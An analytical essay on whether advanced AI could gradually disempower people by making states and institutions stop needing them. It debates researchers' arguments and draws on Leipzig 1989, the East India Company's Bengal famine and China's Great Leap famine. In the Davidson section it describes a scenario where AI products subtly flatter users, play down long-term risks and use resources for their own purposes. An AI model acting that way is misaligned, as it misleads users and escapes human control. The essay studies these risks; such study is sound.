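States have needed their citizens' taxes, labour and military service. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that this reliance helped make states more responsive. Governments that wanted productive workers and motivated soldiers had reason to build schools and extend political rights. South Korea and Taiwan invested in education and the rule of law for economic reasons while they were autocracies, and became democracies about two generations later.

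If most tax revenue came from AI companies, a government would have less reason to educate its citizens or keep their goodwill. Some oil-funded states are already independent of their citizens in this way, though to a lesser degree. Citizens might keep the vote, but politicians would lose less by ignoring them between elections.

States need officials because someone has to decide how the law applies, such as whether a late form has a good excuse or whether a rule fits an unusual case. An AI system could do this work more cheaply and consistently. If its controls worked, it would not take bribes, build up a rival power base or resist an order on principle. Citizens might welcome much of this change because it would reduce corruption and speed up service. But officials can take bribes and refuse unjust orders because they make their own decisions, and a government that automates their jobs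 removes both possibilities.

Kulveit and colleagues make a similar argument about culture. Beliefs that ruined the communities holding them have tended to disappear with those communities. If AI systems can produce ideas and pass them to one another, a harmful belief could outlast the people it harms.

### Soldiers who refuse: Leipzig in October 1989

Even a dictatorship needs people to carry its weapons, and Kulveit and colleagues see two safeguards in this. A government cannot do too much harm to the groups it recruits from, because its forces might overthrow it or let others do so. Individual soldiers and whole units can also refuse particular orders.

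On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig to demand reform in communist East Germany. The authorities had assembled roughly 8,000 police, soldiers and members of workers' militias. A few days earlier, a militia commander had written in the local newspaper that his men would defend socialism with weapons if they had to. Many people feared a massacre like the one in Beijing four months before.

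Some militia members stayed away or refused to act against the marchers, who might include their neighbours and workmates. Helmut Hackenberg, the party's acting district head, telephoned Berlin for instructions and got no clear answer in time. He ordered the forces to pull back, and the march passed without shooting, a month before the Berlin Wall opened.

The refusals were partial, and several other things help explain the outcome. The crowd was peaceful and much larger than the authorities had expected. Six well-known local people, including the conductor Kurt Masur and three party officials, appealed for calm over loudspeakers. The leaders in Berlin were divided, and the Soviet Union kept its troops in their barracks. Nobody can know how many men would have fired if Hackenberg had told them to. But a commander who doubts that his men will obey has a reason not to give the order, so the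 possibility of refusal can restrain a government even when few people refuse.

Refusal does not always succeed. In Beijing that May, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his army against the demonstrators. The authorities replaced him and later imprisoned him, and in June their troops killed hundreds of people, possibly thousands. Refusal fails when a government can find enough others who will obey. AI could give a government replacements for all its soldiers at once, and AI surveillance could help it break up a protest before it grew as large as the one in Leipzig. AI systems can also refuse orders, and researchers have begun to compare their obedience with people's. But the government or company that trains a military system would have a lot of influence over what it refuses.

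### Whether everyone would lose power

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes, the AI researcher Tom Davidson argues that this story is convincing only if it also assumes either that the AI systems are misaligned, meaning that they do not do what people want, or that power ends up with a small group of people. He sees little reason to think that well-aligned AI would leave everyone powerless.

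His economic argument is that if people stop earning wages and AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people and can have AI systems invest for them. If AI systems did earn wages, competition between cheap copies would keep those wages low, and governments could tax whatever was left. In the made-up economy above, a 50% tax on income from capital would raise 80 units. If the government gave that money to workers, they would have 120 units, twice what they earned before AI.

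Kulveit replies that ownership and taxation both depend on the state, which by then would need its citizens less. People who lose their savings today can usually go back to work, but in an economy without wages, anyone who lost their savings or benefits would have nothing to fall back on. The government would also gain economic leverage over its citizens, after centuries in which they had leverage over it.

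Davidson also doubts that the most powerful people would let themselves lose power. A few dozen people run the leading states and AI companies. If they had truthful AI advisers, they would hear about the danger in advance, and they are few enough to reach an agreement. Kulveit thinks this misunderstands how large institutions work, because the person nominally in charge often serves the institution more than they control it. His example is Britain's tax authority, which still collects revenue in the king's name although the king has almost no say in how the government spends it. He expects an institution's AI systems likewise to serve the institution rather than its nominal head.

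A commenter pointed out a weakness in the example, which is that English kings did not lose their power smoothly or unnoticed. Charles I fought his parliament and was executed, and James II lost his throne to an invited rival. Davidson asks why leaders who saw their power fading would not just change the AI systems' goals.

Part of the disagreement is about what "aligned" means. Kulveit counts an AI system as aligned if it does what its developer wants and settles conflicts between those wants tolerably well. He thinks people could still become disempowered with such AI. Davidson would worry much less about gradual disempowerment if AI were that good. He does find one scenario more plausible than he expected, though the AI in it is already somewhat misaligned. Hundreds of companies sell AI products that subtly flatter their users and play down long-term risks. People gradually come to accept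 that AI systems may use resources for their own purposes, and those who object control a shrinking share of the economy.

Davidson guesses that the disempowerment of all humans despite aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. This is a strong objection to the sixth step of the argument but a much weaker one to the third, because Davidson agrees that states would have less incentive to serve citizens whose work had no value, and that most people could lose power without anyone plotting to take it. Someone outside the small group that kept control would lose about as much influence as if all humans had lost power.

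### Whether institutions were displacing people already

Some readers of the paper objected to its starting point, arguing that bureaucracies and corporations have long been taking power from people and that AI would continue the trend. One commenter denied that economies had ever been well aligned with human interests. The commenter argued that people benefited from economic growth even though the economy was aimed at the wrong target, and that the gap between GDP and what people want is now becoming plain as inequality grows.

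A defender of the paper answered that AI differs because it removes the need to keep some people happy and healthy enough to run bureaucracies and corporations. That need gave at least some people bargaining power, though it did not set an exact limit on the harm these organizations could do. The commenter agreed in part and added that a corporation's human members can also restrain it by refusing to take part or by reporting it to the authorities.

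The reply identifies a real difference, but the protection it describes is narrow. An institution has to satisfy the people it needs, who may not be the people it harms. A mining company can pay its engineers well while poisoning a village downstream. Dependence protects the villagers only if the company also needs their labour, business or consent, or if the engineers care enough to object.

### An AI representative for every person

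Another proposal is to give each person an AI representative loyal to them alone. It could read contracts, explain new laws, negotiate with companies and warn people when they are losing influence. Supporters expect people with such advisers to notice when institutions are going wrong and to use votes and courts to stop them.

Kulveit and colleagues recommend AI delegates of this kind, but Kulveit does not think they would be enough, because companies and governments would have AI representatives too. A person who sues a large company today faces a better-paid legal team, but those lawyers are human, and a clever opponent can sometimes outwit them. If both sides rely on AI, the company can pay for a stronger model and more computing time. The company's AI systems can also share information and work towards one goal, while millions of personal representatives each work towards a different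 one.

How much this matters depends on how far extra computing power improves how well an AI system negotiates. If the advantage levels off quickly, a cheap representative might do nearly as well as an expensive one. Kulveit's research group began experiments in which AI systems bargained with each other, but had to cut them back almost entirely for lack of money. He concludes that people would also need a state committed to keeping its citizens powerful, which is a problem if the state no longer needs them.

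### Resistance and the way back

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, August 2026) criticises scenarios of gradual disempowerment for treating the public as onlookers. It argues that Kulveit and colleagues describe many feedback loops that worsen disempowerment and none that slow it. History suggests that people would fight back. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly to demand limits on the use of AI.

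Jedlička also expects countries to take different paths. The European Union has stronger protections for workers than the United States, and China's Communist Party tightly controls companies and public debate. He therefore thinks a single worldwide slide into disempowerment is unlikely. He thinks the greatest upheaval could come before very advanced AI exists, because people will act on what they expect it to do. He calls this possibility a "social singularity".

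His criticism makes a smooth decline less plausible, but resistance can also fail. He concedes that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. Strikes and mass protests also get much of their force from employers' and governments' dependence on people, which AI might reduce. The screenwriters had leverage because the studios still needed their scripts. Opponents of automation are therefore likely to achieve more if they act early, while employers and governments still need them.

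Davidson also argues that a gradual problem leaves time to understand it and respond, perhaps with the help of better AI, and he suggests that much of the work can wait. Waiting is reasonable if people will have as much leverage later as they have now, but Kulveit and colleagues doubt that they will.

The claim that the loss would be permanent needs separate support. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that handing decisions to AI is not enough on its own to make disempowerment permanent. People may keep the right to overrule the system, the means to replace it and institutions that can revise the arrangement. A hospital that uses AI to plan its staff rotas can return to human planners if some people there still know how to do the work. If that knowledge has been lost, returning is slow and expensive. An argument for permanent disempowerment has to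 show that people across a whole society would lose the ability to reverse such decisions. Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to expect this but do not demonstrate it.

### Whether institutions need people less already

If institutions are becoming less dependent on people, office work in the United States is a likely place for it to show. But early research by Yale's Budget Lab found no discernible disruption to the wider labour market in the 33 months after ChatGPT's launch, according to Axios' *The jobs crisis is bigger than AI* (2025).

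Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) describes an unusual combination of rising output and falling employment in a group of industries that includes finance, information and professional services. These industries produce more than 40% of US GDP with about 20% of the country's workers. From November 2022 to early 2026, their employment fell by 1.9%, while private employment elsewhere rose by 4.1%. Their output kept growing, so they needed fewer people for each dollar of it.

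AI is only one possible reason. Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers* (2026) also mentions companies that hired too many people during the pandemic and others that simplified their operations. The timing is another reason to be cautious about blaming AI, since employment in these industries peaked in the month ChatGPT appeared, before companies had time to reorganise around it.

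In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US estimated that the country had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The two organisations attribute the gap to people whom companies never hired, and they name AI only as a possible cause. Irwin and Brown (2026) explain in *1m+ missing jobs* that any effect of AI may be appearing as slower hiring rather than higher unemployment.

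Estimates of missing jobs depend heavily on the assumed growth trend. In *Three Million Missing Jobs*, Gad Levanon, the institute's chief economist, assumed that white-collar employment would have kept growing by 1.9% a year, as it did from 2015 to 2019. That put employment about 3 million jobs, or 8%, below its expected level, which implies about 34.5 million actual jobs against 37.5 million expected. With the same actual employment, assuming growth of 1.3% a year over the seven years after 2019 would halve the gap to about 1.5 million.

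A hiring slowdown may still affect bargaining power. People with jobs can threaten to strike or resign, but people who were never hired cannot, and they draw less public attention than workers who have just lost their jobs. The slowdown may not last, however. Irwin (2026), in *White-collar opportunities drive job openings*, reported on 1 December that finance and professional services led the growth in job openings in October. The job openings rate across the economy reached 4.6%, up from a low of 4% in December 2025, while the rates of hiring and layoffs held steady.

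The labour market as a whole still appears to need people. Axios' *White-collar jobs are under pressure, but the labor market is fine* (2026) noted in June that the most threatened jobs were a small share of the total, and that large industries have often shrunk while overall employment stayed healthy. Farming once employed most workers and now employs very few, but those who left found other work that employers needed done. AI would break this pattern only if it could also do the jobs that displaced workers move into.

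Healthy wages and employment would not rule out a later collapse. Kulveit and colleagues include a simple model in which wages rise during the first stages of automation, because people become more productive at the tasks that remain, then collapse before machines can do everything. Because someone who looked only at pay would see the danger late, they propose more direct measures of dependence, such as the share of GDP that AI produces and the proportion of major company decisions made mostly by AI systems.

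## A firm that governed: the East India Company in Bengal

The East India Company tests the claim that institutions serve people because they depend on those people. It consisted entirely of human beings and could not have operated for long without Indian soldiers, clerks and cultivators. Yet it took control of provinces with about 30 million inhabitants, and within five years of gaining the right to collect their taxes, it presided over a famine that killed roughly one to ten million of them.

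### How a trading company came to collect taxes

London merchants founded the Company in 1600 to trade with Asia. Its royal charter shielded it from all domestic competition, as Donoghue notes in an article on Adam Smith's criticisms of the Asian trade. For a century and a half the Company mostly shipped out silver and brought back spices, cotton and silk. It also hired soldiers to defend its trading posts. In 1757 Robert Clive led about 3,000 of these soldiers, most of them Indian, against the Nawab of Bengal at Plassey. Clive had plotted with Mir Jafar, one of the nawab's generals, who held back his troops during the battle and became nawab after it.

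The Company won again at Buxar in 1764, and the following year the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect the land revenue of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa. Indian officials kept running the courts, the police and the daily work of collection until 1772, so the Company received the revenue without taking on most of the duties of government.

Bhambra (2025), in *Empires, Famine, and the Significance of the Political Economy of Colonialism*, describes how the Company's right to collect tax for the emperor soon became a claim to keep the revenue as private wealth. From 1767 the Company had to pay the British state a share of this wealth, £400,000 a year, which helped Parliament cut the land tax on British property owners by a quarter. Shareholders gained about £200,000 a year in extra dividends.

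The revenue also changed how the Company traded. According to the House of Commons Committee of Secrecy's *Third Report* (1773), the Company used what remained after civil and military costs to buy goods for export. Bengalis were in effect paying for the cloth that the Company took away. The Company called these purchases "the investment", and they grew from about £500,000 in 1766 to £700,000 a year in 1767 and 1768. People in London tended to judge senior officials by the size of the investment and saw heavily laden ships arriving as a sign that Bengal was thriving, although the investment could grow because officials were taking more out of the province.

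### Revenue during the famine

Bengal's rice crop partly failed in 1768. In September 1769 the rains stopped early, and the main December crop withered. In *The Annals of Rural Bengal* (1868), the colonial official William Hunter used the Company's records to reconstruct what followed.

In late January 1770 the new governor, John Cartier, told the directors in London that one district was suffering so badly it would need a small tax reduction. Ten days later he and his Council reported great distress but no shortfall in revenue. In April, after a poor spring harvest, the Council added 10% to the land tax for the coming year, on the advice of its Indian finance minister, Mohammed Reza Khan. In May it wrote that more than a third of the inhabitants of Purnea, a northern district, had died.

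Revenue was a bad guide to hunger because villagers could keep paying for a while by selling their cattle, their tools and eventually their children. They also ate the grain they had saved for seed. Local officials sent warnings, but the Council discounted them, partly because collectors often exaggerated shortages to make the revenue they brought in look more impressive.

Warren Hastings, who became governor in 1772, sent the directors the collections for four years.

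| Year | Conditions | Net revenue (million rupees) |
|---|---|---|
| 1768–69 | Partial crop failure | 15.25 |
| 1769–70 | Main crop fails | 13.15 |
| 1770–71 | Famine | 14.01 |
| 1771–72 | Good harvests, fewer people | 15.33 |

*Chhiattor-er Monnontor*, from the University of Exeter's Famine Tales, attributes the rise in the famine year to the 10% tax increase. Hastings wrote that revenue had not fallen with the population because it was "violently kept up to its former Standard". One method was a customary charge called najay, which made a village's remaining inhabitants pay the taxes of neighbours who had died or fled. If 90 households owed ten rupees each and 30 of them disappeared, the other 60 would owe 15 each. The villages that had lost the most people therefore faced the steepest increases.

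In the year the main crop failed, the Council waived £65,355 of a total demand of £1,380,269, less than 5%. By Hunter's estimate, it spent at most £9,000 on relief. Rice reached about twopence a pound, so £9,000 would have bought roughly half an ounce for each of 30 million people. The Company's annual payment to the British state was more than forty times the amount spent on relief.

The Council also banned the hoarding and export of grain. Hunter, who believed in free trade, thought the ban on hoarding made the famine worse, because it kept prices low in the early months and people ate the remaining stock too fast. He also pointed out that no government could have moved enough food around a province with such poor transport. But the Council could have reduced the tax despite the bad roads.

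Nobody counted the dead, but Hastings estimated after touring the province that at least a third of the inhabitants had gone. Hunter combined that fraction with later estimates of 24 to 30 million survivors and arrived at ten million deaths. Other historians have since proposed far lower totals, down to about 1.2 million, roughly 4% of the population. They point out that officials had no census and seldom left Calcutta, that the few local reports came from unrepresentative places, and that many missing cultivators had moved elsewhere. The demographer Tim Dyson finds ten million barely credible because it implies that the annual death rate rose by at least 500%. The revenue figures also fit a lower total better. If a third of taxpayers had died, the average survivor would have had to pay 50% more to keep revenue level.

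Historians also disagree about how far the Company was to blame. Bhambra cites the historian Irfan Habib, who found no serious famine on record in Bengal under the Mughals. Rajat Datta, who studies Bengal's food crises, denies that colonial rule introduced regressive taxes and distorted markets, because earlier states had both. The Company did not cause the drought, and its predecessors might also have taxed people through it, but Company officials chose to raise the tax in April 1770.

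### Who had a say

Shareholders with at least £500 of stock elected 24 directors, who sat in London and appointed the governor and Council in Calcutta. The Council relied on Indian officials to assess and collect the tax. Everyone in this chain could object to a policy, and some did. In December 1769 Reza Khan and another Indian official, Shitab Rai, proposed that collectors should take a share of each peasant's actual harvest. The Council did not reply. The peasants had no vote, and their main alternative to paying was to leave.

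Some of the Company's employees were appalled by what they saw. Morrisette's *No Occasion for Coffins* describes an anonymous letter from one of them that newspapers across London printed in 1771. In another letter, which the Country Dance and Song Society has catalogued because it mentions balls and concerts, an officer in Calcutta complained that these entertainments were continuing while people lay dead and dying under the windows. He dated it 4 September, and London readers saw it about nine months later, far too late to help.

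The people whose obedience the Company needed most fared better. Richard Becher, its representative at the nawab's court, obtained about 55,000 maunds (roughly 2,000 tonnes) of rice from a district that had escaped the drought and sent it to the Company's troops and their dependants. Most of the soldiers were Indian, like the people who starved, but a hungry army might have mutinied.

### Servants who traded for themselves

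The Company paid its servants small salaries and let them trade on their own account. Many grew rich by using its exemption from customs duties for private deals and by taking presents from Indian rulers. According to the directors, some servants and their Indian agents cornered the supply of rice during the famine and forced peasants to sell even their seed grain. Peasants without seed could not plant the next crop, so this trade also threatened the Company's revenue. The directors repeatedly wrote angry letters demanding the culprits' names, but they never got a satisfactory investigation. Hunter notes that the only senior official to face trial was Reza Khan, who had helped to expose English abuses and was later acquitted.

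The servants also had to get their fortunes home. Many lent money to the French, Dutch and Danish companies, which used it to buy goods in Bengal in competition with the servants' own employer. Others paid rupees into the Company's treasury in Calcutta and received bills that the Company had to honour in London. The Commons Committee of Secrecy's *Eighth Report* (1773) traces the Council's part in this to its decision in October 1769 to issue a public notice.

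Adam Smith saw a further conflict within the Company, which he described in passages of *The Wealth of Nations* reproduced on The Victorian Web. He argued that as a ruler it should want Indian goods to sell for as much as possible, because its subjects made them, but as a merchant it wanted to buy them cheaply. He thought the Company's servants had even less reason to care about Bengal, since they meant to leave with their money and would lose nothing if the country were ruined the day after they left. He blamed "the situation in which they are placed" rather than their character.

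Divided aims within an institution can protect people when some members resist a harmful target. In Bengal, many of the Company's servants worked against its target only to enrich themselves, and peasants had to satisfy both the Company and its servants. A single owner who expects to collect again next year has a reason to leave villagers their seed. When several people are taking from the same village, none of them gains by holding back, because another may take whatever is left. Hastings described a similar problem with tax collectors on one-year leases, who exploited the land ruthlessly because they had no interest in its future. A more united Company might have treated Bengal better out of pure self-interest, though it would also have been harder to remove.

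### How long correction took

The Company's disunity contributed to its downfall. In 1772 a banking crisis spread from London just as the Company faced large bills from India, unsold tea and a dividend it could not afford. Borah argues in *The Total History of the Bengal Famine of 1769-70* that the famine helped to cause the wider crisis. *Colonial India and the Bengal Famine*, a dissertation from the University of California, Irvine, describes a mismanaged Company that nearly bankrupted itself within a few years of taking on a province, which forced the British government to intervene.

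In 1773, eight years after the Company took over Bengal's revenue and three years after the worst of the famine, Parliament lent the Company £1.4 million and passed the Regulating Act. The Act created a governor-general and a supreme court in Calcutta and barred the most senior officials from private trade. News of the famine deaths had caused outrage in London, but Parliament acted when the Company ran out of money and could no longer pay the state its share.

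The new arrangement soon broke down in quarrels between the governor-general and his council. Burke urged Parliament to act again in *Mr. Burke's Speech, on the 1st December 1783*, mentioning inquiries that had gone on without a break for some years. The India Act of 1784 put the Company's government under a board of ministers, 19 years after the grant of the revenue. Parliament ended the Company's monopoly of trade with India in 1813 and made it give up ordinary commerce in 1833. From then on the Company was mainly a government, although it kept its monopolies of opium and salt.

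The Company's own soldiers began the revolt that ended its rule. In May 1857, officers at Meerut imprisoned 85 Indian cavalrymen who had refused to use cartridges they believed were greased with cow and pig fat. Their comrades freed them, killed several officers and marched on Delhi. The rebellion spread across northern India and lasted more than a year. In 1858 Parliament transferred the Company's territories to the Crown, 101 years after the Battle of Plassey and 93 years after the Company gained the right to collect Bengal's revenue.

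For most Indians, Crown rule replaced one ruler they had not chosen with another. Bhambra counts twelve famines in ninety years of Company rule, and reports that famines became more frequent and more deadly in the first forty years under the Crown. The economist Amartya Sen has argued that famines in India ended abruptly once it became a democracy after independence in 1947. Independence came 182 years after the Company acquired Bengal's revenue. Bhambra accepts that functioning democracies may never have had famines, but adds that other kinds of state, including the Mughal Empire, also managed food shortages effectively. In her view, preventing famine depends on whether rulers accept a duty to keep their subjects alive.

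### Why needing Indians did not make the Company serve them

By the early 1780s about nine in ten soldiers in the Company's Bengal army were Indian, and none could outrank even a junior English officer. The Company paid them from the land revenue, and they helped enforce its collection. Most came from Bihar and Awadh, to the west, so few had relatives among the Bengali peasants. The system depended on Indians, but it gave each group a reason to help control another.

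Members of the army sometimes refused orders, usually over their own grievances. In 1766 many of the English officers in Bengal threatened to resign together because Clive had cut their allowances. The soldiers who rebelled in 1857 posed a far greater threat, and the British defeated them partly with Indian troops from other regions. Afterwards the British raised the proportion of European soldiers and mixed recruits from different communities, so that no one group could paralyse the army again. Rulers who discover how much they depend on a group can try to reduce that dependence instead of treating people better.

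The Company's dependence on cultivators had some effect, but it came late. In 1772 Hastings's committee abolished a tax on marriage because it discouraged population growth when the famine had left too few people to work the land. The committee also abolished fines for petty offences and ordered that cultivators receive written statements of what they owed. Hastings recognised that people would leave harshly taxed land if their neighbours were treated more mildly. Officials made these concessions because they needed people, which is an example of implicit alignment. Yet the same committee auctioned the right to collect taxes in return for payments that rose over five years.

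The Company needed soldiers and cultivators, but it could usually do without any particular regiment or village, and it could take much of what it needed by force. Being needed gives people bargaining power when they can jointly withhold what they provide and survive while they do so, but starving peasants could do neither.

### A company with a state's powers

Murphy, in *The British East India Company*, notes that modern scholars call the Company a "company-state" because it traded for profit and also ruled territory. He asks whether its record is an argument against monopolies or against irresponsible rulers. If it is an argument against irresponsible rulers, it is weak evidence about ordinary firms, which cannot tax people or send soldiers to collect. The Crown also gave the Company its monopoly and lent it ships and regiments, including some that fought in the Plassey campaign.

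This objection is largely right. The famine deaths followed from the power to tax, which most firms will never have, and a state with the same power and indifference might have done equal harm. The case is therefore weak evidence of how a company behaves when its customers can shop elsewhere and its staff can resign.

The East India Company's history helps show what keeps ordinary companies within bounds. The Company began as an ordinary trading business in most respects and later acquired an army and a tax base. Grace's argument relied on few people expecting corporations to take over the world. The Company never came close to that, but it did take over Bengal and kept control for a century. Its directors and servants were as human as those of other firms. It differed from those firms in having weapons and a monopoly, and in facing no court or parliament where Bengalis could challenge it.

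## A state that pursued reported output: grain and GDP targets in China

The Chinese government of the late 1950s had better reasons than the East India Company to keep its peasants alive. About 80% of the population worked in agriculture. Their grain fed the cities and paid for imported machinery, and the Communist Party relied on their support. Yet between 1959 and 1961 China suffered the deadliest famine in history. Most of the deaths were in the countryside. Estimates of the total range from 16.5 million, by the demographer Ansley Coale, to 45 million, by the historian Frank Dikötter.

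### How false reports emptied the villages

In November 1957 Mao Zedong declared that China would overtake Britain in fifteen years. The campaign that followed, the Great Leap Forward, merged farms into large communes and pushed labour into industry. About 41 million people, a fifth of the agricultural workforce, left farming between 1957 and 1958, many of them to make iron and steel.

*Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, 2016) describes how local officials competed to report the largest harvests. In June 1958, a commune in Henan province claimed a wheat yield of about 15 tonnes per hectare. By September, officials in Guangdong claimed roughly 450 tonnes of rice per hectare, about sixty times what Chinese farmers harvest today. All 22 provinces in the paper's data overstated their grain output that year. Jilin exaggerated by 13%, Sichuan reported double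 its real harvest, and Shandong reported four times its real harvest.

The state was the only legal buyer of grain. From 1955 to 1957 it based each area's required deliveries on past harvests. In 1958 it switched to estimates of the coming harvest, so an official who exaggerated the estimate could increase the amount villagers had to hand over.

In a made-up example, a village grows 100 tonnes of grain and needs 60 for food and seed. The state takes 30% of the harvest the village reports. If the village's leaders report the truth, it hands over 30 tonnes and keeps 70. If they report 150 tonnes, it hands over 45 and keeps 55, which is 5 less than it needs. The next year, the harvest falls to 85 tonnes because some villagers have gone to work at a furnace. The leaders cannot admit to the earlier lie, so they report 150 tonnes again, and the village keeps 40.

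The real system did not apply a fixed percentage to whatever officials claimed, since thirty per cent of Shandong's reported harvest would have been more than the province grew. Leaders in Beijing knew the reports were exaggerated but corrected them by far too little. In November 1958 Tan Zhenlin, the vice-premier in charge of agriculture, allowed for false reporting and still estimated the national harvest at 425 million tonnes, or 375 million in the worst case. The actual harvest was about 200 million.

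The leaders believed they had a glut and worried about what to do with the grain. Mao proposed planting less of it, and the area sown fell by about a tenth in 1959. China also exported more grain that year than in any other year of the 1950s or 1960s.

### Why the best farmland had the most deaths

*The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015) examined whether China had enough food, using data from 19 provinces with 77% of the population and about 87% of the famine deaths. In the table below, the harvests and the state's share come from that sample, while the trade figures and estimated deaths come from Fan and colleagues and cover the whole country.

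| Year | Harvest (million tonnes) | Share taken by the state | Net grain trade (million tonnes) | Famine deaths (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 142 | 19% | 2.9 exported | up to 1 |
| 1959 | 123 | 24% | 4.2 exported | 4.1 |
| 1960 | 106 | 19% | 2.7 exported | 10.1 |
| 1961 | 101 | 16% | net imports | 2.1 |

The harvest was smallest in 1961, when far fewer people died than in the year before. Bad harvests alone therefore cannot explain the deaths.

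After the state took its share of the 1959 harvest, the villages had enough grain left for an average of 2,329 calories per person per day. Meng and colleagues estimate that people needed an average of 804 calories a day to stay alive, and 1,871 for heavy work and healthy growth in children. The survival figure is very low, and the 2,329 calories include grain that the villages had to keep for seed and animals, but the average was still well above the higher standard. The state would have had to take 73% of the harvest to push the average below the survival level.

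If there was enough food on average, some places must have had far less than others. Meng and colleagues found that during the famine, death rates were higher where farms produced more food per person, a pattern absent in ordinary years. Because official harvest figures from the Great Leap might still be false, they also estimated output from weather, soil, land area and rural population, and got the same result. The 1990 census also supports this finding, since counties with good growing conditions had unusually few survivors born around the time of the famine.

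Their explanation is that the state took more from productive regions and did not adjust its demands when harvests fell short. In their example, two farming regions and a city each need 100 tonnes of grain. In one year out of five, both regions' harvests fall by 20%. The state takes the same amount every year, set so that all three places average about 134 tonnes.

| Tonnes of grain | Region A | Region B |
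|---|---|---|
| Normal harvest | 250 | 170 |
| Average harvest, allowing for bad years | 240 | 163 |
| Taken by the state every year | 106 | 29 |
| Harvest in a bad year | 200 | 136 |
| Left in a bad year | 94 | 107 |

People in Region A go hungry despite having better land, because their harvest falls by more tonnes than Region B's. The city still receives 134 tonnes. If the state had adjusted its demands, the bad year's 336 tonnes would have given each place 112.

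Officials needed more than a year to verify a harvest, so the state often based its targets on output from two or more years before. Meng and colleagues estimated the harvest the state would have expected by taking the harvest of two years earlier and adding two years of growth at the recent average rate. The further a province's real harvest fell below that expectation, the more people died. They calculate that this mechanism explains 32% to 43% of the famine deaths. Other causes, such as political pressure on local leaders, could explain the rest.

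Fan and colleagues give a different explanation for why the system was inflexible. When floods ruined crops in 1954, the state cut its demand on Hubei province from 1.95 million tonnes of grain to 1.5 million and sent in 0.45 million tonnes from elsewhere. It made similar adjustments in 1956 and 1961. The system could therefore respond to a poor harvest, and Fan and colleagues attribute its failure in 1959 and 1960 to leaders not knowing how bad the harvests were. The two explanations are compatible. False reports raised the state's expectations, and the state didn't lower its demands because it had no accurate count after the harvest.

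### What happened to people who gave warnings

By the middle of 1958, officials had good reason not to report bad news. Mao had made Premier Zhou Enlai and the economic planner Chen Yun confess to excessive caution. Pan Fusheng, the cautious party leader of Henan, lost his post, while the enthusiastic Ke Qingshi joined the Politburo.

In July 1959, during a party conference at Lushan, the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, wrote Mao a letter criticising the Great Leap's excesses and the false reports of high yields. Mao treated the letter as an attack on the party's policy and had Peng removed from office. In the campaign that followed, the party purged or punished more than three million of its members.

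Meng and colleagues describe Peng as the only senior leader known to have raised the possibility of famine, although Fan and colleagues note that his letter did not mention famine. The conference ended in August, before the state collected its grain in October and November. If Peng's colleagues had acted on his concerns, they could have reduced the deliveries that left so many villages without food the following spring. Instead, his fate frightened local officials into reporting high output again.

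A few local officials reported shortages in 1959. Beijing told them to find their own solutions, and several months later they replied that the problem was under control, although it had become worse. In Xinyang, a prefecture in Henan, at least a million people died between October 1959 and April 1960. Local leaders persecuted peasants who resisted the grain collections and stopped refugees from leaving, which also helped to hide the famine.

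Honest reports of poor harvests were hard to recognise because villages had long understated their output to keep more grain, a practice newspapers had campaigned against. Some leaders therefore dismissed such reports or blamed them on lax enforcement of collective farming.

The leaders had few other ways to learn the truth. The government controlled the press, and because private grain markets were banned, rising prices could not reveal a shortage. Local officials staged scenes for visiting leaders. Xue Muqiao, who directed the national statistics bureau, advised his provincial colleagues to report whatever pleased their superiors and keep the real figures in case Beijing asked for them.

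Many officials nevertheless tried to help. Fan and colleagues compared the flow of grain that Beijing controlled with the flow that the provinces controlled. In 1959, provinces with worse famine were already releasing more grain to their villages from local stores, often without telling Beijing. But Beijing did not reduce its demands on the worst-hit provinces until 1961. Fan and colleagues conclude that provincial officials knew about the famine and the central leaders did not. These secret releases saved some lives but also helped hide the policy's failure.

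That conclusion assumes that Mao would have acted if he had known. In *Mao's Great Leap to Famine*, Dikötter argues that Mao did know, because he received many reports from the countryside, and still demanded more grain. *Re-examining the History of the Great Famine in China through Documentary Evidence* (Zhou 2016) uses Chinese archives to argue that the Great Leap's failure was soon evident and that officials deliberately ignored it. The grain flows fit either account, since a leader who knew and did not care would have sent no more relief than one who did not know. The response to the 1954 floods is some evidence that Beijing helped when informed, but nobody could blame those floods on Mao's policy.

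### Whether the need for peasants ended the famine

The famine is a serious problem for the argument that institutions serve people because they need them. The Chinese state needed its peasants' labour more than almost any modern government has needed anyone's, yet it took the food that many of them needed to survive.

The best reply is that this need forced the government to change course within about three years. In the summer of 1960 it began sending city workers back to their villages to replenish the exhausted farm workforce. It let families cook at home again and grow sweet potatoes for themselves, and it sometimes ignored illegal trade in food. In 1961 it sent large amounts of grain to the countryside and began importing more grain than it exported. Its share of the harvest fell from a peak of almost 30% in 1960, by official national figures, to about 10% by 1965. It never tried to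 restore the most extreme policies.

Some of this fits the reply well. The government could not keep feeding factory workers if farmers were too weak to plant crops. The harvest fell again in 1960, partly because starving villagers had eaten the seed and were too ill to work. A government that got its food from automated farms would not have faced this limit. The party also had political reasons to stop. It blamed the famine on bad weather and corrupt officials, and let peasants punish some of their local leaders.

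But the government needed peasants as much in 1959 as in 1961, so this need cannot by itself explain why policy changed when it did. Fan and colleagues estimate that more than 14 million people had died by the end of 1960. In 1959 and 1960 the government had both the food and the means to help. The grain exported in 1959 could have fed about 22 million people for a year, by Meng and colleagues' standard for the food needed for heavy work, and state granaries still held 16.5 million tonnes in 1960.

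Fan and colleagues explain the timing by when information reached the leaders. Mao learned about Xinyang on 24 October 1960. He asked senior colleagues to investigate other regions and sent his bodyguards to their home villages to report what they saw. In early 1961 Liu Shaoqi, the party's second-ranking leader, spent two months in his home area in Hunan and learned how false the harvest figures were. The government then reversed most of the remaining policies. On this account, the leaders had a reason to act because they needed the peasants, but they still had to find out that something was wrong.

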